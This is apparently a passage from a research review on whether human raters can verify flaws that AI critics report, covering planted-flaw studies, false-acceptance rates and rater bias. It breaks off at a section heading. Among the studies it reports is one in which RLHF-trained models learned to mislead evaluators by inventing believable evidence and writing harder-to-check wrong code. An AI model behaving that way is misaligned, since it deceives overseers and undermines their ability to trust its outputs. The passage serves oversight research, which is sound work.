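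So the outsider should mark the antibody's cross-reaction as confirmed and answer "cannot tell" on whether it invalidates the result. A specialist might be able to confirm or reject the whole objection, so "cannot tell" reflects only this rater's limits on this claim and is a reason to ask someone else. If the form lacks that option, nobody will know to ask. A rater who trusts the critic may answer "yes", which treats the critic's authority as evidence of its accuracy, while a cautious rater's "no" penalizes the critic for knowing more than the rater.

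### Effects that nobody can observe yet

Some flaws depend on what happens later. A prediction with a date, like the astronomer's eclipse, can be checked by waiting, and the right verdict until then is "cannot tell". Checking is harder when even the outcome doesn't settle the question. Wentworth imagines an expensive, one-off product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. One worker builds a backup connector, the product launches, and it fails. The worker doesn't know whether the connector was faulty, and finding out would be a large project in itself.

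Suppose a critic had warned before the launch that the connector was faulty. A successful launch would refute the warning, because the product needs every part, but a failure would barely support it. If each of the 100 parts has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, the product fails about 63% of the time, and a failure raises the chance that the connector was faulty only from 1% to about 1.6%. A rater who marks the warning "confirmed" after a failure credits the critic for something that any of the 99 other parts could have caused. The warning may also lead someone to replace the connector, in which case nobody learns whether the critic was right unless someone examines the old one.

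Christiano's suggestion of attacking the system shows how to test some predictions now. For example, a tester can check the prediction that somebody will break into a server by trying to break into a copy of it. Where no such test exists, the rater can split the claim. If a critic writes that every user can read a password file and that thieves will therefore steal it, the rater can confirm the file's permissions and should answer "cannot tell" about the theft. If there is only one yes-or-no box for the whole comment, a rater who confirms the permissions also confirms the prediction of theft.

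### A standard that moves

If someone has set a noise limit, a rater can use a sound meter to confirm that a refrigerator is too loud. Without a limit, whether it is too loud depends on what the buyer wants. Wentworth argues that even a purported proof that one refrigerator best serves the buyer's long-term values would not help a buyer who does not understand those values well enough to check the proof's assumptions. A commenter replied that complexity theory has no bearing on such cases. The obstacle is that nobody has specified what to compute, rather than the size of the computation.

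People who grade AI outputs often work out their standards as they go. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed people grading outputs so that automatic evaluators would match their preferences. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs and explain what was wrong with the bad ones before they could state their criteria. Grading then led them to change or refine those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. To stay consistent with earlier grades, one participant gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, which made the record less accurate.

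Drift may not reflect a real change of mind. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern among domain experts and lay users. Some themes became rarer in their criteria after they reviewed outputs, possibly because the outputs narrowed their attention. Language models also tended to draw their criteria from the output they were given. The study leaves open how much of the change was a real shift in people's standards and how much was a reaction to the particular examples they saw.

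A critique can also make it unclear whether a rater already held the standard being applied. Suppose a critic complains that a summary omits the dates of events, and a rater who had never considered dates agrees that this is a flaw. The critic may have reminded the rater of something they already cared about, or it may have introduced a new requirement and then received credit for finding a violation. One test is to have the rater review undated summaries they had previously approved. If the rater now marks all of them down, they are at least applying the requirement consistently. If they object only where a critic has complained, the critique is causing the objections.

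Researchers can also measure drift over a longer period. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves and used the change in a control idea's rating to estimate how far their standards had moved. If the control fell from 6.0 to 5.5 while new AI ideas still averaged 6.0, the AI system would have improved by half a point even though its raw scores had not changed. Anyone collecting verdicts on critiques over several months could include a few old claims in each batch to measure drift in the same way.

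When a written standard settles whether something is a flaw, the rater should apply that standard, even if they would have chosen a different one. If the standard doesn't cover the case, the rater should answer "cannot tell". More evidence or a better-qualified rater won't help here, because somebody has to decide what is required. On a yes-or-no form, each rater makes that decision privately, so a disagreement about requirements is recorded as a disagreement about facts.

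### How much a yes-or-no form can hide

Suppose a critic reports 100 flaws. Raters can check 60 of them, and they correctly find that 45 are real and 15 are not. They can't tell about the other 40. If the grading form includes a "can't tell" option, the results show a precision of 75% on the claims raters could check, and an overall precision between 45% and 85%. If the form only allows "real" or "not real", raters who give the critic the benefit of the doubt will report 85%, and raters who demand proof will report 45%. Neither figure shows the uncertainty about the other 40 claims, so when different teams grade two critics, a difference in scores might only reflect how each team treats claims it can't check.

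If raters can answer "cannot tell", anyone who trains a critic on their verdicts must decide how to count that answer. Counting it as a rejection teaches the critic to report flaws that are easy to confirm and omit deep ones, while counting it as a confirmation teaches it to make claims that nobody can check. Leaving those verdicts out avoids both incentives, but then the critic gets no feedback on its hardest claims, and its score covers only the others. Raters may also choose "cannot tell" to save effort. To catch this, a developer can mix in a few claims that a careful person is known to be able to settle, and require a reason for each "cannot tell". The reason also helps determine whether to pass the claim to a specialist, set a date to look again, or settle the standard for judging it.

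## How well do people recognise planted flaws once a critique points to them?

In the Azerbaijan example, researchers could check a rater's verdict against the writer's note of the planted error. Such notes also let researchers count how many raters report a planted flaw, with and without critiques. The writer knows about the flaw before any critic or rater sees the answer, so raters' gullibility can raise this count only if a critique names that flaw.

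### Summaries with a hidden error

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws to check that their critiques helped raters rather than misled them. For each question, they collected three summaries of a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. A model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honest and one meant to mislead. Six raters worked on each question. Three worked without critiques, one on each summary, and three had up to eight critiques from a model, ordered by how helpful the model predicted they would be. Raters could adopt a critique with a click, edit it or write their own, with no time limit.

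Raters working alone found the planted flaw in a misleading summary 27% of the time, and raters with critiques found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the gain of 18 points is about two and a half times its own standard error and probably not due to chance. In one case, the summary said that Israeli soldiers took away the mother of a girl called Yafa in the winter of 1990, and the model's critique pointed out that they took her father. An unassisted rater found this error too.

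The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether the raters' other critiques were valid. They accepted 73% of the critiques from unassisted raters and 71% of those from assisted raters. With the model's help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per summary.

The critiques helped, but assisted raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and the planters rejected more than a quarter of the critiques that raters put forward. The rejection rate is less certain than the miss rate, because the planters had notes only on the planted flaws and had to use their own judgement for critiques about anything else.

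Paul Christiano, who had previously worked with the OpenAI team, thought the misleading summaries were the cleanest test in the study. He called the work probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI outputs in a realistic domain, but said it did not yet convincingly show that the approach would work in practice. He was not fully satisfied with the control for time spent. Ideally, he would have measured whether critiques made people's overall ratings faster and more accurate, as judged by others who had read the text carefully. The effects on that measure were small, and a clear result would have taken a huge amount of human time.

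### Did the critic miss the flaw, or did the rater?

An assisted rater can miss a planted flaw because no critique named it, or because one did and the rater passed over it. The percentages from Saunders and colleagues do not separate these two cases. Unassisted raters missed 73% of the flaws, and critiques helped raters find another 18% of the flaws, about a quarter of those they would otherwise have missed. The critic may have named only a quarter of those missed flaws, with raters accepting every one, or it may have named half, with raters accepting half of those.

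In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 short programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, and compared 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developer worked alone. In another third, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT, and in the rest, from a review that named every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote these last reviews themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told the developers that they were automatically generated.

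Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Those who started from ChatGPT's review also found 50%, and those who started from the complete review usually reported 100%. ChatGPT's reviews identified only 42% of the issues on average. In one program, for example, ChatGPT missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8. Anyone who knows that hexadecimal means base 16 can confirm that bug by reading the line.

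In this experiment, the main problem was that ChatGPT failed to name many of the flaws. But its review also changed how people searched. Developers who started from it found hardly any planted issues beyond those it had named. If they had kept the 42% that ChatGPT named and found half of the rest, as people working alone did, they would have reached about 71%. This estimate is probably too high, since ChatGPT may have named the issues that people find most easily, but the developers who started from its review actually found no more than those who had no AI review. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the developer has submitted their own.

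The 100% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because every comment in the complete review was true and a developer who kept them all without reading them would have scored 100% too. The developers took about as long with this review as without one, which Tufano and colleagues attribute to the time needed to interpret the comments and check them in the code. That suggests they did not simply accept everything. But they also kept an average of 89% of the issues in ChatGPT's ordinary reviews, so they were generally inclined to accept what they were given.

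People sometimes reject correct help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an AI fact-checking assistant on sentences where a model was not very confident in its own rating. When the assistant's verdict was right and raters saw it with the evidence and reasoning, they reached the right verdict 86% of the time.

Researchers can test whether raters can tell good criticism from bad by planting errors in the criticism itself. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with an AI judge of teaching videos. Experts rated how far they agreed with each of its outputs, some correct and some containing planted errors. They rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs.

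The reliability of an expert's approval therefore depends on how often the AI judge is wrong. If half of the judge's outputs were wrong, about 62% of those the experts approved would be correct. If only a tenth were wrong, the figure would be about 94% with equally skilled experts.

### Bugs that come with a description

McAleese and colleagues planted bugs on a larger scale to train and test CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. In one example, a Python function was supposed to return *n* separate empty lists. The contractor changed the code to `[[]] * n`, which repeats a single list *n* times. The result looks the same when printed, but adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. A rater can check this by adding an item to the first list and printing the second.

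McAleese and colleagues also asked the contractors, who had access to a critic model, to check that the model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

Contractors compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They read a description of the planted bug and rated whether each critique had pointed it out, from 1 ("definitely missed") to 7 ("definitely included"). By this measure, both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did.

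Raters agreed more about whether a critique had caught the described bug than about whether it was comprehensive, contained nitpicks or invented problems. When the program had a planted bug with a description, they also agreed more about which of two critiques was better. McAleese and colleagues suggest that a clearly identified bug gives raters something concrete to judge by.

However, the description also makes the task easier, because a rater who has it only needs to decide whether two pieces of text describe the same bug, not whether the bug is real. The high agreement is a good reason to use planted bugs for grading critics, but it does not show that raters could have confirmed those bugs from the critique alone. Raters agreed less when they had to decide whether a critique had invented a problem, which is closer to what they do with ordinary answers.

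The study has more direct evidence from contractors who wrote their reviews starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer invented problems. The contractors therefore seem to have removed some of the false claims without losing many of the true ones, although this conclusion relies on other contractors from the same pool, who judged which problems were invented.

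### Picking the program that passes

McAleese and colleagues also ran a test in which the ground truth came from running the programs. They had ChatGPT attempt difficult contest-style programming problems many times, then paired a solution that passed the problem's test suite with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which program was correct and could not run either. Some also saw one AI critique of each program.

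The critiques did not significantly help, even though people had room to improve, as they became much less accurate on harder problems. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic could not spot the bugs because it had only one attempt at each program, while getting a correct solution to such a hard problem took many. The critic was also an early version, without the search procedure that later improved CriticGPT's critiques.

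If that explanation is right, the test is weak evidence of how well people recognize bugs, because in most cases nobody had pointed the bug out to them. The rules also removed the easiest way to check a claim, so if a critique had named an input that made a program fail, the contractor would have had to trace it through the code by hand. One program in each pair was correct, so any serious bug the critic reported in it was presumably false. The contractor therefore had to work out which of two critiques to believe, which is harder than confirming a single true one.

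### Planted flaws in harder subjects

Summaries and short programs are fairly easy to check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of correct and flawed solutions to harder questions, in subjects including medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. The datasets include expert notes on the errors.

GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution to each of 191 graduate-level science questions, and experts, most of them with PhDs, usually revised it. The solutions were meant to convince a non-expert who had time to search the internet. The experts also recorded the first wrong step in each solution. For the programming questions, GPT-4 inserted the bugs and the researchers ran tests to confirm them.

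The medical dataset contains GPT-4's own answers to 319 exam questions, mostly ones it had got wrong, rather than planted errors. Two clinicians assessed each answer, and in 97 cases neither chose the official answer. Without planted errors, the researchers could not tell whether the clinicians or the answer key had made the mistake, so they marked these cases as unreliable.

The programming dataset also contains written arguments about whether each program works. Reviewers found problems with the reasoning in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right conclusion. A critic can likewise be right that a program has a bug but wrong about what the bug is. A rater who runs the program, sees it fail and marks the critique as correct has confirmed only that there is a bug.

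The conference version, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), compares individual experts' explanations of what is wrong with an argument to the recorded explanations. Experts identified the recorded problem 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong conclusion, but 26% of the time when it reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. Part of the drop may be because experts disagree about which problem to name.

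Even the location of a planted error can be ambiguous. When given both the correct and the flawed version of each science solution, OpenAI's o3 model picked the same first error as the expert 79% of the time. Anyone scoring critics on planted flaws should therefore check some apparent misses by hand, because a critic may have described the right error but placed it at a different step.

The study tests how well models find these flaws. It does not test whether people judge the solutions better after reading a critique.

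### Do critiques make people more accurate?

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether critiques help people judge better, using exam questions with official answers. The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees but found the questions hard. Some answered alone. Others first saw two AI answers, two AI answers with AI critiques of them, or all of these plus AI critiques of the critiques. The table shows how often people chose the official answer.

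| Exam and AI model | Alone | With AI answers | With critiques too | With critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI answers. The percentages imply that each set had 64 questions, so people got two, one and five more questions right with critiques, then one, three and two fewer after the further round. Differences this small could easily be chance. People scored five to nine points higher than the AI critiques they were reading, so they were not simply copying them. The critiques added little on these questions, though Wen and colleagues call the results promising.

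*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found no overall benefit from two other kinds of help. In the longer of its two studies, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it.

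Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one item on the list would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But an item might only suggest looking up what a Lojban word means, and often fewer than half of the six items were useful. The result shows that a hint about where to look may not be enough. It leaves open how people would do with a complete witness, such as a critique that states the word's meaning and quotes a dictionary.

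In the other study, 192 people questioned an AI model before answering. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis, those who read them did better on the questions the model got wrong. The model was right on three out of four questions, so even a real benefit on its mistakes would have had little effect on the average. Researchers who test critiques should report results for correct and flawed answers separately.

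A planned trial may give a clearer answer. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a randomized pilot in which 50 students will each review research work and lock in their review, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. The researchers will measure whether the feedback helps students find more major problems without reporting more false ones. Giving both groups equal time addresses the kind of concern Christiano had about the 2022 experiment.

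### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

McAleese and colleagues report that their planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than the natural ones contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's code. But the natural bugs were not a fair sample either, since they included none that everybody had missed. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on the natural ones.

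Training on planted flaws can also give a critic blind spots. One version of CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs but might appear in ChatGPT's own code.

How hard planted flaws are to find depends on who plants them. Litvak found the first set of errors planted in psychology papers too basic, because the models caught them easily, and revised the set several times. The best system's score of 71 out of 100 therefore partly reflects how hard Litvak made the errors.

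The share of errors a critic catches also depends on the mix of errors. Litvak spread the errors evenly across categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. Suppose a critic catches 90% of statistical errors and 30% of design errors. It will catch 60% of planted errors if they are split evenly between the two kinds, but only 36% of the errors in real papers if nine out of ten of them are design errors.

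Planted flaws are usually easy to describe, which is their most serious limitation as a test of whether people can recognize a flaw. Someone has to think of the flaw, put it in one place and write a note explaining it, so nearly every planted flaw has a short explanation that at least one person understands. McAleese and colleagues point out that real bugs can be spread across many lines and may be hard to locate or explain, but they did not study such bugs. Experiments with planted flaws therefore probably overestimate how often people can confirm a real flaw once a critic has pointed it out.

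Flaws might be more realistic if models planted them. *Tricky²* (2026) used GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model to add bugs to programs that already contained human mistakes. The researchers write that naturally occurring AI errors would be even more realistic, but that collecting them at scale is infeasible, partly because it is often unclear whether a person or a model wrote the code. Contractors have confirmed some natural errors that CriticGPT found in ChatGPT answers earlier raters had called flawless. Because those errors weren't planted, there was no note describing them to check the contractors' verdicts against.

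## How often do people accept convincing criticisms that are wrong?

Without a record of an answer's flaws, Saunders and colleagues could not tell whether raters had accepted a sound critique of a poor answer or a misleading critique of a good one. In their study of model-written summaries, unaided raters found something to criticize 54% of the time and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. Raters who saw the model's critiques found something to criticize 78% of the time and gave an average score of 4.9. The critiques could have caused these differences by revealing more real flaws, by persuading raters of more false ones, or both.

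The people who planted the flaws in the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, but all of those summaries had a real flaw. If a summary has no flaws, every critique a rater accepts is wrong.

### How much a confirmed flaw is worth

Suppose a critic claims 100 flaws, of which 30 are real. Raters accept 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. They therefore accept 27 real flaws and 14 false ones, so 66% of the 41 accepted flaws are real.

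Now suppose the answers improve, so that only 10 of the critic's 100 claims are correct. The same raters, just as careful as before, confirm 9 real flaws and 18 false ones, so only 33% of the confirmed flaws are real.

In general, let *p* be the share of the critic's claims that are real, *h* the share of real claims that raters accept, and *f* the share of false claims that they accept. Then:

share of confirmed flaws that are real = *p* · *h* / (*p* · *h* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

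The same relationship is simpler in terms of odds:

odds that a confirmed flaw is real = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *h* / *f*

The raters affect only the second factor, *h*/*f*, which is 4.5 in both examples. The first factor depends on the critic and the answers, and it falls when the answers get better but the critic keeps making as many claims. If only 10 claims in 100 were real flaws, the raters would have to cut their false acceptance rate from 20% to about 5% to keep 66% of confirmed flaws real.

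A critic that made fewer false claims as the answers improved would avoid the problem. But if developers score critics by the number of flaws that raters confirm, they reward critics for making more false claims. At a false acceptance rate of 20%, a critic can add 20 confirmed flaws to its score by making 100 more false claims.

### Critics that always find something

Saunders and colleagues had their critic write a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used separate scores to estimate whether the answer had a flaw and whether the critique was helpful. Later models behave similarly when asked for a review. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave single claims backed by statistics to six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and asked for a statistical review. Some claims contained impossible numbers. One reported a customer retention rate of about 75%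 with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, although the stated sample of 2,400 should have given an interval of about 3.5 points.

All six models criticized every claim, including all the valid ones. Each model named the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. But when a marketing claim had a p-value smaller than its test could produce, no model named that flaw in more than 23% of its reviews, and the models usually criticized something else. Some of the other criticisms may have been fair, since a valid statistic can still have weaknesses. But if a critic objects to everything, the fact that it objected is no evidence that an answer is flawed, and the rater still has to work out which answers are.

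McAleese and colleagues found that contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments removed some of its false claims, but the edited reviews still contained more invented problems and nitpicks than reviews by contractors working alone.

### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

False acceptance is easiest to measure when researchers already know which claims are true. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge statements based on Wikipedia that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Half the statements were true and half were false. Each worker judged 20 statements under one of five conditions, including no help, ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, and a ChatGPT explanation of why the statement was true or false.

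ChatGPT reached the wrong verdict on 22% of the statements. On those, people with its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help. Across all the statements, people were right 74% of the time with an explanation, 73% with the paragraphs and 59% without help, and they read the explanations in less than half the time they took to read the paragraphs.

People followed a wrong explanation 65% of the time and a correct one 87% of the time. About 83% of the explanations they agreed with were therefore correct, compared with 78% of all the explanations, so their agreement added very little information. If raters treated critiques the same way, then in the example with 30 real flaws among 100 claims, only about 36% of the flaws they confirmed would be real.

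Raters who check critiques usually have more evidence, because they can read the source or run the program. But wrong explanations still misled some people in this study who had the source text. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw both it and the Wikipedia paragraphs were right 43% of the time, while those who saw only the paragraphs were right 54% of the time. Many participants said the explanations were convincing because they quoted the paragraphs, even where the quotes or the reasoning were wrong. People who rejected a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave those same places for his death and burial.

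In the longer of the two studies by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other study, talking to the model made people more likely to give its answer whether or not it was right, multiplying the odds by about 4.5 when the answer was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong.

### What makes a false claim persuasive

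A critic trained on raters' approval might learn to be convincing instead of correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with answers rather than critiques in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using automatic rewards designed to imitate human ratings. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, with three minutes for an answer about a long passage and ten minutes for a program, which they could run.

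Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more believable evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote. One of these passed 27% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program for the same task passed 58% but failed the rater's first test.

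Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's training setup. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they gave the full text to both the reward model and the model being trained, and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human ratings.

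People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, so the experiment still shows that a model can become more misleading without becoming more accurate. It doesn't show how often normal training has this effect. The problem Chandna and colleagues found could also arise when training critics, because a rater who can't see the relevant evidence is in the same position as that reward model. The effect isn't inevitable, though. When the researchers cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as its reward rose.

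The number of claims may matter as much as their quality. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI systems changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message length and speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

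Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought it had "lied or made things up". The researchers had not asked these people to check anything, and changing an opinion on policy is different from confirming a bug. A rater who tests one claim against a program is much less likely to be misled. Raters are more like the people in the experiment when they read a long list of objections and then score the whole answer, and they may mark the answer down because the list is long. Showing raters one short claim at a time would reduce this risk.

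### Does being told where to look change what people see?

A critic tells the rater that something is wrong and often where it is. Radiologists have studied how similar information affects their judgement of interval breast cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening mammogram and before the next scheduled one. Radiologists re-examine the earlier mammogram to see whether the screening missed something. Houssami and Hunter (2017) report in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* that radiologists usually class 20–25% of these cancers as missed in such reviews.

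They also cite a pilot study in which radiologists who knew they were reviewing interval cancers called some of the earlier mammograms suspicious more often than radiologists who saw the same mammograms unannounced in their routine work. The size of this effect is uncertain. In an Italian program, radiologists who reviewed the mammograms blind, mixed with normal ones, classed 22% of the cancers as missed. In a Spanish study, radiologists who knew a cancer had followed but not its location classed 23% as missed. The two programs differed in other ways, so the similar figures don't rule out a bias.

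Individual radiologists sometimes change their minds on review. *Screening mammographic interval cancer review* (Godden, Russell and colleagues, 2018) compared nine readers' original decisions with their later opinions of the same mammograms. In 53 of 85 instances, a reader who had originally passed a mammogram later said that the woman needed further assessment. The study counted only cancers that the review had classed as visible, at least in hindsight, so the rate for all interval cancers would probably be lower.

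These changes of mind could come from new information or from deference. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* distinguishes misperception, where the radiologist doesn't notice the lesion, from misinterpretation, where the radiologist notices it but doesn't find it suspicious enough. Similarly, if a rater overlooked the word "judges" in a summary, a critique that points it out supplies new information. If the rater had already read the phrase and thought it acceptable, a critique that only repeats the objection adds no evidence, so a change of mind may be deference.

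In the mammogram reviews, a later diagnosis had established that the woman had cancer, so hindsight could distort the judgement of whether the cancer was visible earlier, but not of whether it existed. A rater judging an ordinary critique who expects to see a flaw may see one in a harmless phrase, and there is no later test like the diagnosis to correct the mistake.

Radiologists limit the bias partly by controlling the order in which they see the evidence. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, the reviewers looked at the screening images before the diagnostic ones. They also had a separate category for cancers visible in retrospect but too subtle to count as missed. The five radiologists in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* first scored 110 examinations blind. All five scored both breasts as normal in 53 of these,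 which counted as true negatives without further review.

Raters can follow the same order as the radiology study and record their own view of the answer before they read the critique. They should not adopt its rule that a flaw doesn't count if nobody sees it unaided. That rule suits a study of what radiologists could reasonably have caught, but here it would exclude every real flaw that people recognize only with help. The earlier record shows that a rater changed their mind, but the witness is needed to establish whether they were right to.

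### Mixing in critiques known to be false

A developer can measure false acceptance by mixing critiques known to be false with the critic's ordinary ones. Raters shouldn't know which are which. The simplest way to get false critiques is to have someone write them about sound work, such as a plausible report of a bug that isn't in a program that has passed thorough tests. The share of these false critiques that a rater accepts estimates *f*. The share of accurate critiques of planted flaws that the rater accepts estimates *h*.

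These two rates also make it possible to estimate the critic's precision from the overall share of claims that raters accept, *a*:

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

In the first example, raters accepted 41% of the claims, so *p* = (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30, which is the true share. The calculation corrects the critic's score but doesn't identify which 14 of the 41 confirmed flaws are false. It also needs many controls. If a rater's true rate of accepting false critiques is 20%, an estimate from 20 false critiques has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and one from 100 has a standard error of four.

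The study by Pradhan and Goley shows why controls matter. The models criticized every bad statistic, so they would have seemed excellent at detecting bad statistics if the study had not included valid claims. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* also used controls, mixing 90 normal mammograms with the interval cancers so that the three reviewers would not assume there was always something to find. If raters accepted false critiques as often as the *EduPanel* experts accepted planted errors (56% of the time), only 41% of the confirmed flaws in the first example would be real. These studies support using controls to measure false acceptance, but they don't test whether controls also make raters more careful.

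The controls need to be as convincing as the critic's own mistakes. If a person invents clumsy objections, raters will reject them easily and *f* will look too low. A better method is to run the critic on sound answers, since critics that object to everything will supply plenty of false claims of their own. Each claim still needs a careful check, because an answer that seems sound may have a flaw everyone has missed. Some claims can be shown to be false even if the rest of the answer is flawed. If a critique says that a function crashes on an empty list and a test shows that it doesn't, the claim is false whatever other bugs the program has.

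### Letting someone answer the critique

Another remedy is to show the rater a rebuttal. Si and colleagues tested a simple version by having ChatGPT argue both that a statement was true and that it was false. Showing people both arguments raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's one-sided explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation had been right.

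Whether showing both sides improves overall accuracy depends on how often the original explanation is right. These figures suggest that it would slightly reduce accuracy at ChatGPT's 78% and increase it below 60%. If the same rates applied to a critic with only 30 real flaws in 100 claims, raters would judge about 61 claims correctly with both sides and 51 with the critique alone. Rebuttals are therefore most useful when the answers are good and most objections are wrong, because that is when false acceptance does the most damage.

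In the study by Recchia and colleagues, the opposing arguments helped people when the model was wrong, but also made them move less towards its answers in general. Overall, their final probabilities were less accurate than those of people who hadn't read the arguments (Brier scores of 0.376 and 0.329 respectively, where lower is better). Both experiments suggest that opposing arguments make people defer less, without making them much better at telling when to defer.

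Some of the benefit may also come from the model's weak arguments for the false side. In about 27% of the cases that Si and colleagues analyzed, both of ChatGPT's arguments supported the same answer, which revealed the correct one. When the model's arguments were better, they misled people. One defended a false statement about the baseball manager Joe Torre with the made-up claim that he ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. A stronger model could write a false rebuttal that is as convincing as a false critique.

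Neither experiment tested a rebuttal that answers a specific objection with evidence. In the *STORYSUMM* case of the curse, for example, a rebuttal could have quoted the line the raters overlooked, and the raters could have checked it without trusting the rebuttal's writer.

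## What has confirmation shown about AI-reported flaws in real work?

Nobody plants flaws in ordinary work, so checking whether a critic was right requires other evidence. People can ask for a second opinion, watch whether the author changes the work, or try to reproduce the failure. Researchers and companies have counted all three as confirmation, though some depend much more than others on someone's opinion of the critique.

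### Answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique a large set of ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT had trained almost entirely on code. When a critique named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

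Confirmation here was the judgment of a contractor who could see the critique. The 24% is not CriticGPT's precision, because in the other cases the contractor may have rejected the claim or accepted it as a minor problem.

The gap between 24% and 6% may have two causes. CriticGPT may have picked out answers that were worse than the average "flawless" one, and its critiques may have lowered raters' opinions of them. If unaided raters would downgrade 6 of every 100 "flawless" answers, and CriticGPT flags 25 of the 100, including all six, then unaided raters would downgrade 24% of the flagged answers, and selection alone could explain the gap. If CriticGPT flags more than 25, selection can't explain the whole gap, and the critiques must account for the rest. For example, if it flags 50, including all six, unaided raters would downgrade only 12% of them.

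A further trial could separate the effects by giving the flagged answers to new raters without the critiques. If those raters downgraded 10%, selection would account for 4 points of the gap and the critiques for 14. To tell how much of the 14 points came from real flaws and how much from raters accepting false critiques, researchers would need a check that doesn't rely on raters' impressions, such as running a program or looking up a fact.

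McAleese and colleagues also caught more problems, and saw fewer invented ones, when they prioritized answers whose critiques scored highly with their reward model. This is some evidence that the critiques were informative. But the reward model was trained to predict contractors' ratings, so it may also have favored critiques that contractors tend to believe.

### Comments that programmers act on

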